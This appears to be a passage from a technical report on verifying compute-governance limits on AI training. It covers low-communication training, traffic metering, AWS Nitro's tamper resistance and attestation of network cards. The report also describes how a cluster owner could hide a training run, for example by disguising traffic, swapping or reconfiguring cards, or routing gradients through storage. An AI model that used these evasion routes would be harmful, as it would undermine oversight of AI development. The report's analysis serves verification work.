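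The penalty remained in a smaller test where the copies averaged their parameters after every step and had no time to drift apart. Belilovsky and colleagues attribute much of it to noise. Each copy computes its gradient from only a small share of the examples, so the gradient is noisy, and the copy's optimiser transforms it before averaging can cancel the noise.

This makes the size of each group of chips important. If an owner splits 100,000 chips into ten groups, each training one copy, the number of copies is well within what researchers have tested. Splitting them into pods of 128 would mean about 780 copies, eight times as many as in the largest of these tests. Small pods might therefore hinder a large run even if the links between them were fairly fast.

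Longer intervals between exchanges can also harm training. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Larger models therefore seem to tolerate many copies better but long intervals worse. Compression also has limits. In Google's tests, four-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09%, while two-bit updates raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B trained successfully with two-bit updates, probably because it used error feedback.

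Memory is also a constraint, because each group has to hold a whole copy of the model. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter, and DiLoCo stores five. At four bytes each, a 100-billion-parameter model needs 2 terabytes instead of 1.2, although the streaming version of DiLoCo can keep most of the extra data in the servers' main memory. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that low-communication training can weaken rules based on cluster size. But Rahman also expects small groups to run short of memory, which pushes developers towards training a smaller model on more data than is efficient. Splitting one copy over several groups avoids this, but the groups then have to send each other intermediate results throughout training.

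Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled a different limit, the point at which even a well-connected cluster can't move data fast enough. They estimated that in a three-month run with 2024 technology, chips would start to sit idle above about 10^28 operations, and that runs above about 10^31 would be impossible. Both figures are at least a thousand times the EU's threshold, so today's rules can't rely on physical limits of this kind for enforcement.

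### Reinforcement learning and inference

The proposals for bandwidth limits mostly address pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now use a growing share of their chips for reinforcement learning and inference, which produce different traffic.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many of the machines only write answers, so they never exchange gradients, but they need updated parameters from time to time. Suppose a group of servers receives a new copy of a 72-billion-parameter model every ten minutes and writes 10,000 tokens per second. It receives an average of 240 megabytes per second and, at four bytes per token, sends about 40 kilobytes per second. A card would record large, regular downloads and very little upload traffic. Traffic among the smaller set of machines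 that computes the gradients would still look like ordinary training.

A limit on outgoing traffic would barely affect the machines that generate answers. A pod allowed to load models quickly to serve users can also receive updates for reinforcement learning. Rahman considers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning easier to spread over distant machines than pretraining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pretraining but acknowledges that future agreements may have to cover post-training and inference.

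Distributed inference remains a source of false alarms, because servers that share a model pass intermediate results to each other for every token.

### Why a speed limit loses more than a meter

Covenant-72B's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a speed limit can still slow training. The table assumes 20 copies of the model, each behind one link, and shows how long the traffic for 30 steps would take. Computing those steps takes 20 minutes.

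| Speed limit per copy | Ordinary training | Covenant-72B's method |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 2.7 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 8 Gb/s | 2.3 hours | 37 seconds |
| 1 Mb/s | 2.1 years | 3.5 days |

A limit of 8 Gb/s would make ordinary training about eight times slower but would slow Covenant-72B's method by only 3%, so it no longer does much to limit training. The 1 Mb/s limit proposed for pods would still make Covenant-72B's method about 250 times slower. That proposal allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic. Covenant-72B's participants already sent about 4,200 times less than ordinary training would have required, though they received only about 220 times less. The 1 Mb/s limit therefore still works against this method, but it has lost much of its safety margin, and it also leaves the least room for legitimate work.

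A meter doesn't need the traffic to be large enough to slow anything down. A Covenant-72B participant would download about 2.5 terabytes per day and upload 134 gigabytes. By the earlier estimate for text inference, a pod with 16 times as many chips would take in only about 7 gigabytes of text per day. Byte counts could still separate the two, but the verifier would have to look for different signs:

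- **Lower rates.** Covenant-72B's downloads average about 29 megabytes per second. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server test, ordinary training produced about 1 gigabyte per second, so an alarm set just below that would miss the newer method.
- **Fewer bursts.** Streaming methods send a small fragment at nearly every step. Daily totals would be more useful than a search for sudden peaks.
- **Indirect routes.** Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service. A table of traffic between pairs of machines would show each one communicating with the storage service and never with the others.
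- **Shared equipment.** *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) studies how to schedule DiLoCo's exchanges on infrastructure that is also serving users, so the two kinds of traffic can be mixed on the same links.

The location of the traffic may help the verifier. When copies of a model in training are in different buildings, their updates have to leave the data centre, and often cross the storage and outside-facing network, where many clusters already have DPUs. But backups and copies of finished models also add up to terabytes. A byte count could therefore justify asking the owner for an explanation, but the verifier would need other evidence to check the answer.

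### An experiment that could decide it

Published tests don't compare ordinary training with training many copies of a large model, which is the case that matters most. Belilovsky and colleagues tested 96 copies of a model with half a billion parameters. Google compared eight copies of a 9-billion-parameter model with ordinary training. Covenant-72B used up to 20 copies but had no matching ordinary run for comparison.

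A decisive test would be to train a model of at least 70 billion parameters twice on the same data, once in an ordinary cluster and once as 100 or more copies behind a fixed bandwidth limit. The two runs would then be compared by how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. If the limited run needed only 10 or 20% more, a determined owner would cover the cost, and the limit would be useless for governance. If it needed ten times more, the limit would still be worth imposing.

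Metering needs a separate test, in which the owner would run the same low-communication job alongside inference, reinforcement learning and routine backups, and try to disguise it. Analysts who saw only the cards' byte counts would then have to pick it out from weeks of records, including some weeks with no hidden training.

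## What AWS Nitro protects against, and what it does not

An owner who can tamper with the card that counts traffic doesn't need to disguise a training run. AWS's Nitro System is a good test of how well a card can resist tampering, because its cards control the servers they sit in. AWS designed the system to keep out both customers and its own staff. But AWS as a company still controls the cards, and a cluster owner who installed similar ones would have the same control.

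### The parts of a Nitro server

*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes the design. Nitro underlies every type of machine that AWS's rental service, EC2, has launched since the start of 2018. According to the paper's chapter *The components of the Nitro System*, each server has a main board, whose processors run customers' software, and one or more Nitro cards. All networking and storage goes through the cards.

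One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the whole server. Others handle the network, remote storage and local drives. The cards share a case and power supply with the main board, but they have their own chips and firmware and communicate over a private network inside the server.

The Nitro Security Chip is on the main board. It intercepts any attempt to write to the memory that holds the board's firmware, and it can hold the main processors in reset, which stops them from running anything. The third part, the Nitro Hypervisor, is software that divides a server into virtual machines for different customers. It has no networking software and no command line, so nobody can log in to it. Bare-metal servers run without the hypervisor, so the cards and security chip alone protect the firmware.

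### How a server starts

The Controller checks everything else before the main processors can run:

1. The security chip holds the main processors in reset.
2. The Controller starts from code that the factory built into its chip. It hashes and checks the early stages of its own firmware.
3. If nothing has changed, a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that protects keys, unlocks the data needed to continue. If something has changed, the data stay encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.
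4. The Controller opens an encrypted drive that holds the firmware for the whole server, and checks the main board's firmware.
5. The Controller tells the security chip to release the main processors. On a server with virtual machines, they load the hypervisor from a read-only drive that the Controller presents to them.

Customers can't change the firmware, even with full control of the main processors. According to Perspectives, the blog of Amazon engineer James Hamilton, only AWS can update it, through the Nitro System. The Nitro Controller and the other cards accept signed updates while customers' machines keep running. This makes a verifier's job harder, because AWS could change a card's firmware the day after an inspection without any visible interruption.

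The network card routes packets, enforces limits, and applies each customer's security groups, which are lists of permitted connections. Newer cards also encrypt traffic between rented machines if the servers at both ends have compatible cards. The 256-bit encryption also detects changes to the data. The keys are readable only inside the cards' own memory, so neither customers nor AWS's operators can read them.

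Because of this encryption, a verifier that tapped a cable between two such servers could count bytes, but it couldn't compare a sample of the gradients with a repeated computation unless AWS built a way to release the keys or the unencrypted data.

### What AWS promises about its own staff

AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's machine, or open customer data on encrypted storage. Even the most senior operators can use only a limited set of administrative commands. The system logs each command, and none gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as applying this promise to machines with GPUs and with Trainium, its own AI chip, so the promise covers the kind of server that trains large models. AWS has also made these limits a contractual commitment in its service terms.

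With this design, AWS's engineers can't log in to a customer's server to investigate a rare fault, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. A sealed meter that nobody could log in to would have the same drawback.

The promises concern customers' data and wouldn't prevent AWS from counting bytes. But a rule in AWS's *Passive communications design* would complicate the reconstructed metering scheme. The Controller never opens a connection to AWS's management network. It waits for commands, and AWS's control software requests logs and measurements from it. AWS treats any attempt by the Controller to connect outwards as a sign of a bug or an intrusion.

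A card that sent signed reports to an outside collector would break this rule. AWS could instead collect and forward the reports, but then it could delay or withhold them. Or it could let the verifier query the cards directly, but that would add another entry point to a system that is secure partly because it has few of them.

### The 2023 review

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to examine its promises about Nitro. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) assesses seven claims, which Liguori lists in English in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Three are that AWS employees have no way to log in to a server, read customers' protected storage, or read encrypted network traffic. The fourth is that no administrative command can reach customers' data. The fifth and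 sixth are that every use of these commands requires authorisation and is logged. The seventh is that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

NCC concluded that the design fully supported all seven. Operators receive digital tokens that expire quickly and work only for specified resources, and quotas limit how many servers one operator can affect. Redford and Kuan therefore expected that a malicious operator would do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. They also concluded that AWS's procedures would stop an operator or a Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions to the software.

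The evidence came from AWS. The reviewers interviewed Nitro engineers, watched demonstrations by screen sharing, and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that the real servers matched the design. They also excluded several parts that matter to a verifier:

- the Nitro cards and their firmware
- the hypervisor
- a general assessment of the services that control EC2
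- the security of the buildings
- attackers with physical access, whom they excluded or left to a separate study

The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro without a login for its staff, but weak evidence about what any particular card is running. It provides no evidence that a card would resist someone who could open the server. Wilson (2026) says in a set of AWS conference slides, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, that the security chip protects against physical attacks, but the review did not test this.

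Redford and Kuan also gave no assurance about later changes to the technology or to AWS's policy, whether voluntary or forced. AWS's incentives partly reassured them, since reading customers' data would damage its business. Those incentives would not help if AWS were the inspected party and wanted to hide its own training run.

### Formal proofs since 2025

In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that the engine became generally available in June 2026 on all rented machines with Graviton5, AWS's newest general-purpose processor. AWS used formal verification on it, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case the proof covers.

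According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the rest of the hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and how much memory each receives. For any operation that touches a customer's memory, it must send a request to the isolation engine, which checks the request before carrying it out. The engine also wipes memory before another customer can use it.

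To prove confidentiality, the engineers compare two states of the system that look identical to an observer but contain different private data. After any operation, the two states must still look identical. For example, a customer's private value might be 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. If an operation copied that value somewhere the observer could see, the observer could tell the states apart, and the proof would fail.

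The models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) and had grown to 330,000 by the following June. The proofs assume that the hardware and compiler work correctly. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, they cover core operations such as creating virtual machines, but not yet the management of PCI devices. The GPUs and network cards that AI servers depend on heavily are usually PCI devices.

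The isolation engine doesn't count or block network traffic, so it can't serve as a meter, but the proof method may still be useful for one. Engineers could put a very small byte counter on a card, prove that the card's other software can't change the counts, and leave the complicated networking functions outside the proof. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, which would give them more to check than NCC had in 2023. But a proof covers only the version that the engineers verified, and AWS could replace that version.

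In 2025, AWS also introduced a way for customers to check the software on their rented machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains that a customer can use this check to shut out even its own administrators. The check still depends on AWS. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) examined a related feature, isolated compartments inside rented machines, and concluded that users have to assume the hypervisor is not malicious.

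### Whom the design keeps out

| Who might interfere | What they control | Does Nitro stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant | Software on the rented machine | Yes, by design |
| Another tenant on the same server | Software on a neighbouring virtual machine | Yes, by design, with partial proofs on Graviton5 |
| One AWS employee | Some administrative commands or code | Yes, according to the 2023 design review |
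| Several AWS employees acting together | Possibly enough approvals to release new software | Uncertain |
| AWS as a company | The design, the signed updates, the control software and the buildings | No |
| A government that can compel AWS | Potentially anything AWS controls | No |
| An owner who installs its own cards | The servers, cables and building, and usually the cards' settings | No |

The rule against unapproved software restrains individual employees, who can't approve software alone, but not AWS itself, which runs the approval process. If AWS's management decided to release firmware that reported false byte counts, the cards would accept it as a normal signed update.

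Nitro therefore suits the case described earlier, in which a regulator limits an AI developer that rents from a cooperative cloud company. But AWS is not always neutral. Amazon trains its own Nova models, so it is both the cloud company and the developer. It has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which trains models on AWS's chips. A regulator that relied on AWS's reports about either company would want a second source of evidence.

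### An owner with its own cards

Nitro's strongest defence against removal is that the server can't start normally without the Controller. This works because AWS designs the cards and the main board to depend on each other. But a cluster owner who chooses their own servers can buy ordinary boards that start without any special card.

The owner could also replace the card. Ramhorst and colleagues built an open-source SmartNIC that looks like a standard network card to the operating system, so existing programs can run on it unchanged. This shows that training software does not inherently need a card with a regulator's meter. The owner could leave the approved card in place for ordinary traffic and send gradients through another one.

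The owner might be able to reconfigure the card without new hardware, since the owner normally holds its passwords. Nitro's customers can't reconfigure their cards because the cards accept commands only from AWS's control software. An owner who ran the equivalent software could issue those commands.

NCC's review describes how a Nitro component and its environment each check that they belong together, which prevents anyone from moving the component into a different environment. These checks protect AWS from an unfamiliar card in its network, but they wouldn't protect a verifier from an owner who controlled both the component and the environment.

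A tenant has to use the card AWS installed, but an owner can choose which card to install, or install none. Stronger encryption or a cleaner hypervisor wouldn't solve this problem. A verifier needs some way to take that choice away from the owner, or at least to find out when the owner has changed the hardware.

### Outposts, where the customer holds the building

AWS Outposts comes closest to a counter-example. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes it as a way for customers to run AWS services on Nitro-based hardware in their own facilities. In AWS's data centres, guards and cameras control the entrances, and staff must pass two-factor checks at least twice to reach the servers. With Outposts, the customer controls the building, but AWS still owns and maintains the equipment and manages it remotely from one of its regions (groups of data centres). Outposts therefore shows that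 a company can put a card in someone else's building and keep control of the card's software.

AWS adds one physical part for this setting, the Nitro Security Key. This small removable device works with the TPM to protect the encrypted drive that holds the server's firmware. Destroying the key makes the stored data unreadable, so a customer can return the equipment without giving AWS the data. The key doesn't detect whether someone has connected an extra cable or moved an AI chip to another server.

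Three other things could discourage tampering. The first is the contract. Because AWS owns the equipment, it can forbid customers to open or alter it and end the service if they do. An ordinary business would then lose equipment it depends on and might have to pay damages. The threat is weaker against a state or a company that expects to gain far more from a secret training run. AWS would also have to discover the breach first, and a court order wouldn't help much if the customer's government refused to enforce it.

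The second is tamper evidence, such as seals on a rack or sensors that record when someone opens it. This evidence remains even if the customer puts everything back before an inspector arrives. But seals show only that someone opened the rack, and the customer may have an innocent explanation, such as a leak or a fire alarm. Sensors need power and a trustworthy way to report, and the customer may control both.

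The last is dependence on AWS's remote service. If an Outpost loses its connection, running machines generally continue, but the customer can't start new ones. Someone could therefore escape supervision by starting a job and then disconnecting the equipment. Hardware failures would gradually make this harder, since the customer would need AWS's service to start replacement machines. A customer with enough spare machines already running could delay this problem.

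Outposts customers also have little reason to cheat in this way. They pay AWS to manage the equipment, and a server without its Nitro card would be useless to most of them. AI chips, however, may keep most of their value in another server. A customer who removed GPUs from a supervised rack would lose the rack but could still train with the GPUs.

Outposts equipment mostly serves ordinary business computing. AWS AI Factories, announced in December 2025, are closer to the training case. AWS installs and runs dedicated AI servers in a customer's data centre, and the customer supplies the space and power. This could give AWS control over the software on a large cluster that it doesn't house. The customer would still have physical access, unless the contract gave AWS or another party control of the rooms.

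### Could a regulator take AWS's place?

A regulator that fully replaced AWS would have to approve the hardware, release firmware updates, run the control software day and night, and replace broken cards. A mistake in any of these jobs could stop a training run. AWS has thousands of engineers and earns money from doing this work well, while a regulator might lack both the staff and the owner's confidence.

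A more realistic arrangement would leave AWS, or another cloud company, in charge of daily operation. The regulator would receive the byte counts and the log of administrative commands, and would have to approve changes to the counting code. Its inspectors could compare the number of cards in the logs with the number in the building. This could work when AWS supplies a cluster to someone else. If AWS trained the model itself, the regulator would need another company or an independent body to operate the cards.

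The cluster could also use servers that AWS didn't design. AWS rents out Mac minis, each in a metal enclosure with a Nitro Controller connected by cable, so a separate controller can manage another company's computer, at least for a cloud service. But this isn't evidence that such a controller could stop an owner from disconnecting the cable and using the computer without the controller.

Foreign owners may refuse this arrangement. Outposts customers accept remote control by an American company in return for a managed service, whereas a treaty would impose similar control on owners who might prefer to run everything themselves. A joint operator with staff from several countries might be more acceptable, but no such body runs AI clusters today.

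### What inspection, seals and leasing would have to add

Inspectors would first need an inventory of every AI chip, network card and cable in the cluster. They could then seal the servers and record each repair. Checking only a random sample would catch widespread replacement but could easily miss a small bridge between two groups of servers.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers and the owner has replaced the cards in 50 of them. If inspectors open 60 servers at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one replacement. If the owner has replaced only two cards, which may be enough for a bridge, the chance falls to about 12%. Inspectors would therefore have to check the seals on every server, even if they opened only a few.

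Inspectors also have to visit often enough to matter. If they came every 30 days, a 100-day training run would span at least three visits. The owner could remove the hidden cards before each visit and put them back afterwards, but if seals were used, the owner would also have to forge or replace each one without leaving a trace. Random visit dates would make this harder, and cameras could cover the time between visits.

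The cards could be built to resist physical tampering. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) covers the encryption engine in a Nitro card. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and its physical requirements range from ordinary commercial parts to enclosures that detect an attack and erase their keys. A regulator could require the stricter protection for the whole metering card. This would make it harder for an owner to extract a key or alter the counter, but it would not stop an owner from adding another card without touching the first.

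Leasing would be most useful if the lease covered the whole rack, including the AI chips. If only the cards were leased, the owner could unplug them and keep training. With a whole rack, the leasing company could require the return of every failed part, use its own staff for repairs, and refuse to supply spares that didn't match the inventory. The main board could also be built not to start without the approved card, as AWS's is. Inspectors would still have to look for links between the AI chips that bypassed the card, and for unleased chips elsewhere in the building.

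A convincing test would put such a rack in a building controlled by an independent team of engineers, and give them several weeks and a substantial budget. They would try to move gradients past the meter without relying on an undetected broken seal or an incomplete inventory. The 2023 review couldn't provide this evidence because it included no hands-on testing and no physical attacker.

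## What a card can prove about who is in the cluster

Inspectors who have listed and sealed a cluster's network cards need to check later that the same cards are still in place. A serial number on a label is easy to copy. Attestation is better evidence because the card signs its statement with a secret key that should never leave the chip.

NVIDIA supports device attestation on more than its DPUs. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists BlueField-3, three generations of ConnectX cards and the newest NVLink switch chip. ConnectX cards carry the gradients in most of NVIDIA's designs, but they can't run a verifier's meter. A verifier could therefore get signed identities from many back-end networks that can't supply independent byte counts.

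### From a built-in secret to a chain of certificates

The cards follow an industry standard called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. Each chip has its own random secret. When the chip starts, permanent code hashes the first piece of firmware and combines the hash with the secret:

new secret = F(old secret, hash of the next firmware)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can recover the old secret from the new one. The permanent code blocks access to the old secret until the next restart and passes on only the new one. The firmware then repeats the process for the next piece. Each stage derives a key from its secret, and the stage before it signs a certificate for that key.

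Changing one byte of firmware changes every later secret and key. Altered firmware can't sign with the approved firmware's key because it never receives the secret used to derive that key.

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates. The first three come with the card's software image. NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory during production, and the card creates the last two each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware. The sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and the card signs its statements with this certificate's key. A verifier should record the fourth certificate, because it stays the same when the owner updates the firmware.

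### The challenge and the signed list

An owner could save a valid statement, load different firmware and send the old statement again. SPDM, the protocol for requesting these statements, prevents this with a fresh random number:

1. The verifier sends a random 32-byte number to the card's management controller.
2. The card signs that number together with a list of measurements, which are mostly hashes of its firmware and settings.
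3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware version.

The attestation request described in NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* requires the management controller's password, which the owner normally holds. The owner can therefore refuse or delay a request, but can't forge the result without the card's key.

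NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 entries. Five have published reference values: a version number, the card's model, and hashes of the firmware for its security controller, network chip and Arm cores. The other six are hashes of the individual card's security settings and of the counters that stop it from loading old firmware. A verifier would have to record those six at the first inspection and ask the owner to explain any later change.

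None of the entries covers traffic counters, network policy, the server, its GPUs or the card's location. The programs on the Arm cores, where the reconstructed scheme would run its metering software, have no separate entry either. A successful challenge therefore shows that a device with this card's key started with known firmware and responded after the verifier chose the random number, but not that the card's byte counts are correct.

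To support signed byte counts, the chain would need another stage, in which the firmware hashes the card's operating system and the metering program, then certifies a key that only the metering program can use. DICE allows extra stages, but NVIDIA's documented chain stops at the sixth certificate. Even a longer chain would describe the software only as it was when it loaded. An attacker who exploited a bug in the running program could change the counts without changing any hash.

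### A protocol for cluster membership

The following protocol is a reconstruction that assumes NVIDIA or another card maker has added that stage. Its four steps are to enrol the cards, bind each one to a server, record the traffic and compare the reports.

To enrol a card, inspectors would read its serial number and fourth certificate, challenge it on the spot, and record its server, slot and switch port. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, describes how a second organisation can issue a certificate for a device's key. BlueField-3 has spare slots for such certificates, but NVIDIA's management interface only supports signing with the slot that holds NVIDIA's certificate chain. A verifier could keep a private list of approved keys instead, but each check would still rely on NVIDIA's certificates.

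The second step binds the card to a server. NVIDIA Infra Controller, a data-centre management program, keeps a record that groups each server with its DPU, but the owner runs that software and could edit the record. For stronger evidence, the verifier could have the server's other chips sign the same random number. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes signed reports from AMD and Intel server processors and from NVIDIA GPUs. An Intel service can check GPU evidence, but it gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

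In the third step, two cards check each other's certificates before they open an encrypted connection. Each card can then count bytes under the other card's identity instead of under an address the owner assigned.

Finally, the verifier rejects reports from cards that failed the challenge and draws a map from the rest. Each card is a point, and a line joins any two cards that exchanged more than a set amount of data that day. Cards joined directly or through other cards belong to the same cluster.

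Shared storage complicates this definition, because a hundred unrelated servers that all read from one storage machine appear on the map as a single cluster. If the verifier leaves storage off the map, an owner can pass gradients through it, as Covenant-72B's participants did with their updates. The verifier would have to mark storage separately and ask the owner about servers that both write and read large amounts at regular intervals.

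### When two cards disagree

Suppose A1's card and B1's card both passed the challenge, but A1's card reports sending 20 gigabytes to B1 in an hour and B1's card reports receiving only 14.

The cause may be their clocks. At 400 Gb/s, 6 gigabytes takes 0.12 seconds to send. If B1's card ended its hour 0.12 seconds early, in the middle of a burst, it would have left those 6 gigabytes for the next report. Running totals help separate this from a more serious problem:

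| | A1's total sent to B1 | B1's total received from A1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one hour | 20 GB | 14 GB | 6 GB |
| After two hours, if the clocks differed | 40 GB | 40 GB | 0 GB |
| After two hours, if data are still missing | 40 GB | 28 GB | 12 GB |

A fixed difference between clocks can't produce a gap that keeps growing. If the gap reaches 12 gigabytes, the verifier can check the switch. Suppose both servers connect to the same leaf switch and exchanged data only with each other. If the switch received 40 gigabytes from A1 and delivered 40 to B1, then B1's card is undercounting, and inspectors should remove it for examination.

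If the switch delivered only 28 gigabytes to B1, it either dropped the other 12 or sent them out of another port. The verifier can look for a port with 12 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing traffic. If no listed card is connected to that port, the verifier has found an unlisted machine, perhaps one that obtained B1's encryption key.

Real counters rarely match this neatly. *CrossCheck* (2026) uses similar comparisons to find faulty data in long-distance networks. In one large network, the two ends of a link disagreed only 0.02% of the time about whether the link was working. Traffic counts are much less consistent. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (2026) reports that counters at the two ends of a link matched exactly in barely one-sixth of snapshots, and that every router had a consistent offset between incoming and outgoing traffic. Data-centre counters may match more often, but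 a verifier that required exact agreement would probably raise constant false alarms.

Any tolerance would let an owner who can falsify a card's count hide some traffic. A fully used 400 Gb/s link carries about 4.3 petabytes per day in each direction, so a 1% tolerance would allow a daily discrepancy of 43 terabytes, about 17 times the roughly 2.5 terabytes that one Covenant-72B participant downloaded per day. The verifier could narrow the tolerance by first measuring each device's usual offset, but the comparison would still miss hidden traffic if the owner falsified the card and switch counts consistently or sent the data through unlisted equipment.

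### Machines that are not on the list

Unlisted machines are the most serious gap, because a machine with no connection to the listed cards does not appear in their reports. Baker and colleagues distinguish accounting for all the computing in known data centres from making sure there are no hidden data centres. Network cards can help with the first task but contribute almost nothing to the second.

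Inside a known data centre, inspectors can compare the list with a physical count and with the owner's purchase records. The records help only if they are complete, and smuggled chips wouldn't appear in them. Version 2.1 of NVIDIA Infra Controller raises an alert when an expected GPU is missing, but a verifier also needs to find GPUs that should not be there.

Electricity use could reveal a large omission. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs draws roughly 120 kilowatts, or 0.12% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, so a meter for the whole site could easily miss one rack. About 4,000 hidden GPUs would fill 56 racks and draw 6.7 megawatts, nearly 7% of the load, which would be much harder to pass off as cooling or measurement error. Baker and colleagues focus on rules for thousands of chips running for months, so power checks are better suited to their purpose than to finding a small bridge between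 two groups of servers.

For hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues rely partly on the layers that involve people, with satellite images as a weaker supplement. A whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people help hide the site and how loyal they are to the owner. The success of interviews depends on whether those people can lie undetected.

### Which chips are behind a card, and where the card is

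O'Gara and colleagues want evidence of which AI chips took part in a training run, but the protocol identifies network cards. If the GPUs also sign the verifier's random number, each GPU's certificate should appear only once, which prevents the owner from counting one GPU twice. The signatures don't show which card each GPU uses, because the owner controls the server software that collects them and could forward the random number to a GPU in another building.

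In a 72-GPU rack, a card can also carry data for GPUs that aren't next to it, because any GPU can pass its gradients to another over NVLink. The rack's NVLink switches can sign statements too, but these don't show which GPUs are connected. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists measurements of the switches' firmware and start-up software, but not the GPUs connected to them. So inspectors would have to trace the connections at enrolment, seal the rack and record later repairs.

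The same inspection can establish where a card is, and seals can provide evidence that nobody has moved it. Between visits, the verifier could use the timing method proposed for exported chips, with a trusted server nearby. The SPDM request described above is unsuitable because the management controller starts a task and the verifier has to keep asking whether it has finished. A one-second response would show only that the card was within 100,000 kilometres of the server by fibre, so it could be anywhere on Earth.

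A location check needs a separate exchange in which the card immediately returns a short code that only it can calculate. Forwarding the message to a distant card adds delay, so the owner can't make that card seem closer. But BlueField-3's internal PCIe switch adds about 500 nanoseconds of delay, and a timing uncertainty of that size corresponds to 50 metres. The check might therefore identify the building but not the rack. The owner could also move the GPUs and leave the card in place.

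### Failed checks in practice

Public reports of attestation problems mostly concern GPUs and server software. There appear to be no public figures on how often DPUs fail a challenge or how often NVIDIA revokes their certificates. The GPU cases are still relevant to DPUs, which use the same kind of signed measurements and reference files.

Some genuine devices fail attestation. In December 2026, Google Cloud still listed a known issue where one GPU measurement might not match its reference value. The workaround was to stop and restart the virtual machine, which would interrupt a training run. NVIDIA also repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the repair changed the GPUs' measurements, so older drivers could reject working GPUs until the owner updated the software.

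Reference values can also be missing. In March 2025, a prospective buyer asked on NVIDIA's forum, in *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, about an H200 firmware version that had no reference file. BlueField-3 files are now available, but only recently; an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* listed support as coming "in a future release". The files' format can also make it harder for a verifier to use one program for every manufacturer's cards. IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a review from an internet standards group, found in 2025 that a ConnectX-7 file lacked the label that general-purpose software needs to sort its entries by product.

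NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using a GPU if any certificate in its chain has been revoked. On a BlueField-3, revoking the fourth certificate would affect one card, but revoking the third could make every card that shares it fail attestation at once. A scheme that automatically blocked failed cards could halt a whole cluster because of a problem at the manufacturer.

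Changed software can also pass the check. A developer loaded a modified NVIDIA driver module and the check still succeeded, as described in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The measurements may not have covered that module. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises a study of Keylime, an open-source system that monitors software on servers. The study found that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms and that five vulnerabilities let attackers avoid detection.

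A verifier therefore needs a way to handle failures without stopping the cluster immediately or letting the owner ignore them. The owner could have a day to restart or replace a failed card, while its switch port and the cards at the other end of its connections continue to count its traffic. This works for scattered failures but not for a missing reference file that affects every card of one model. To prevent that kind of failure, the verifier could confirm that the reference values exist and test each update on a few cards before the owner installs it on the rest.

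## Who signs the firmware and sets the policy

Testing an update in advance does little for a verifier if the owner can install a different one. Four separate powers determine what a network card does: signing its lowest-level firmware (which runs before anything else), choosing the operating system that would run the metering program, setting the network policy, and issuing the certificates a verifier uses to check the card's attestation.

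| Card | Signs the lowest firmware | Chooses the operating system | Sets network policy | Issues attestation certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA BlueField | NVIDIA | Owner | Owner | NVIDIA |
| AMD Pensando | Probably AMD | Unclear | Owner | Probably AMD |
| Intel IPU | Probably Intel | Probably the owner | Owner | Probably Intel |
| AWS Nitro | AWS | AWS | AWS, with customers' own rules for their machines | AWS |

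The entries for who signs firmware and issues certificates on AMD's and Intel's cards are inferred from common practice, in which the chip's manufacturer keeps the signing keys. Red Hat has previewed support for Intel's IPU in OpenShift, its software for running clusters of servers, which suggests owners can choose that card's operating system.

On BlueField, NVIDIA and the owner hold two powers each. The metering program and its policy would both fall on the owner's side.

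### How BlueField decides what to run

In secure boot, each piece of software checks the signature on the next piece before starting it. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that the first code on a BlueField card is in read-only memory. This code reads a public key stored outside the main chip, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, which can't be reset once burned. If an owner substituted another key, the hashes wouldn't match and the card would stop booting. If they match, the code uses the key to check the first changeable firmware, which then checks the next piece.

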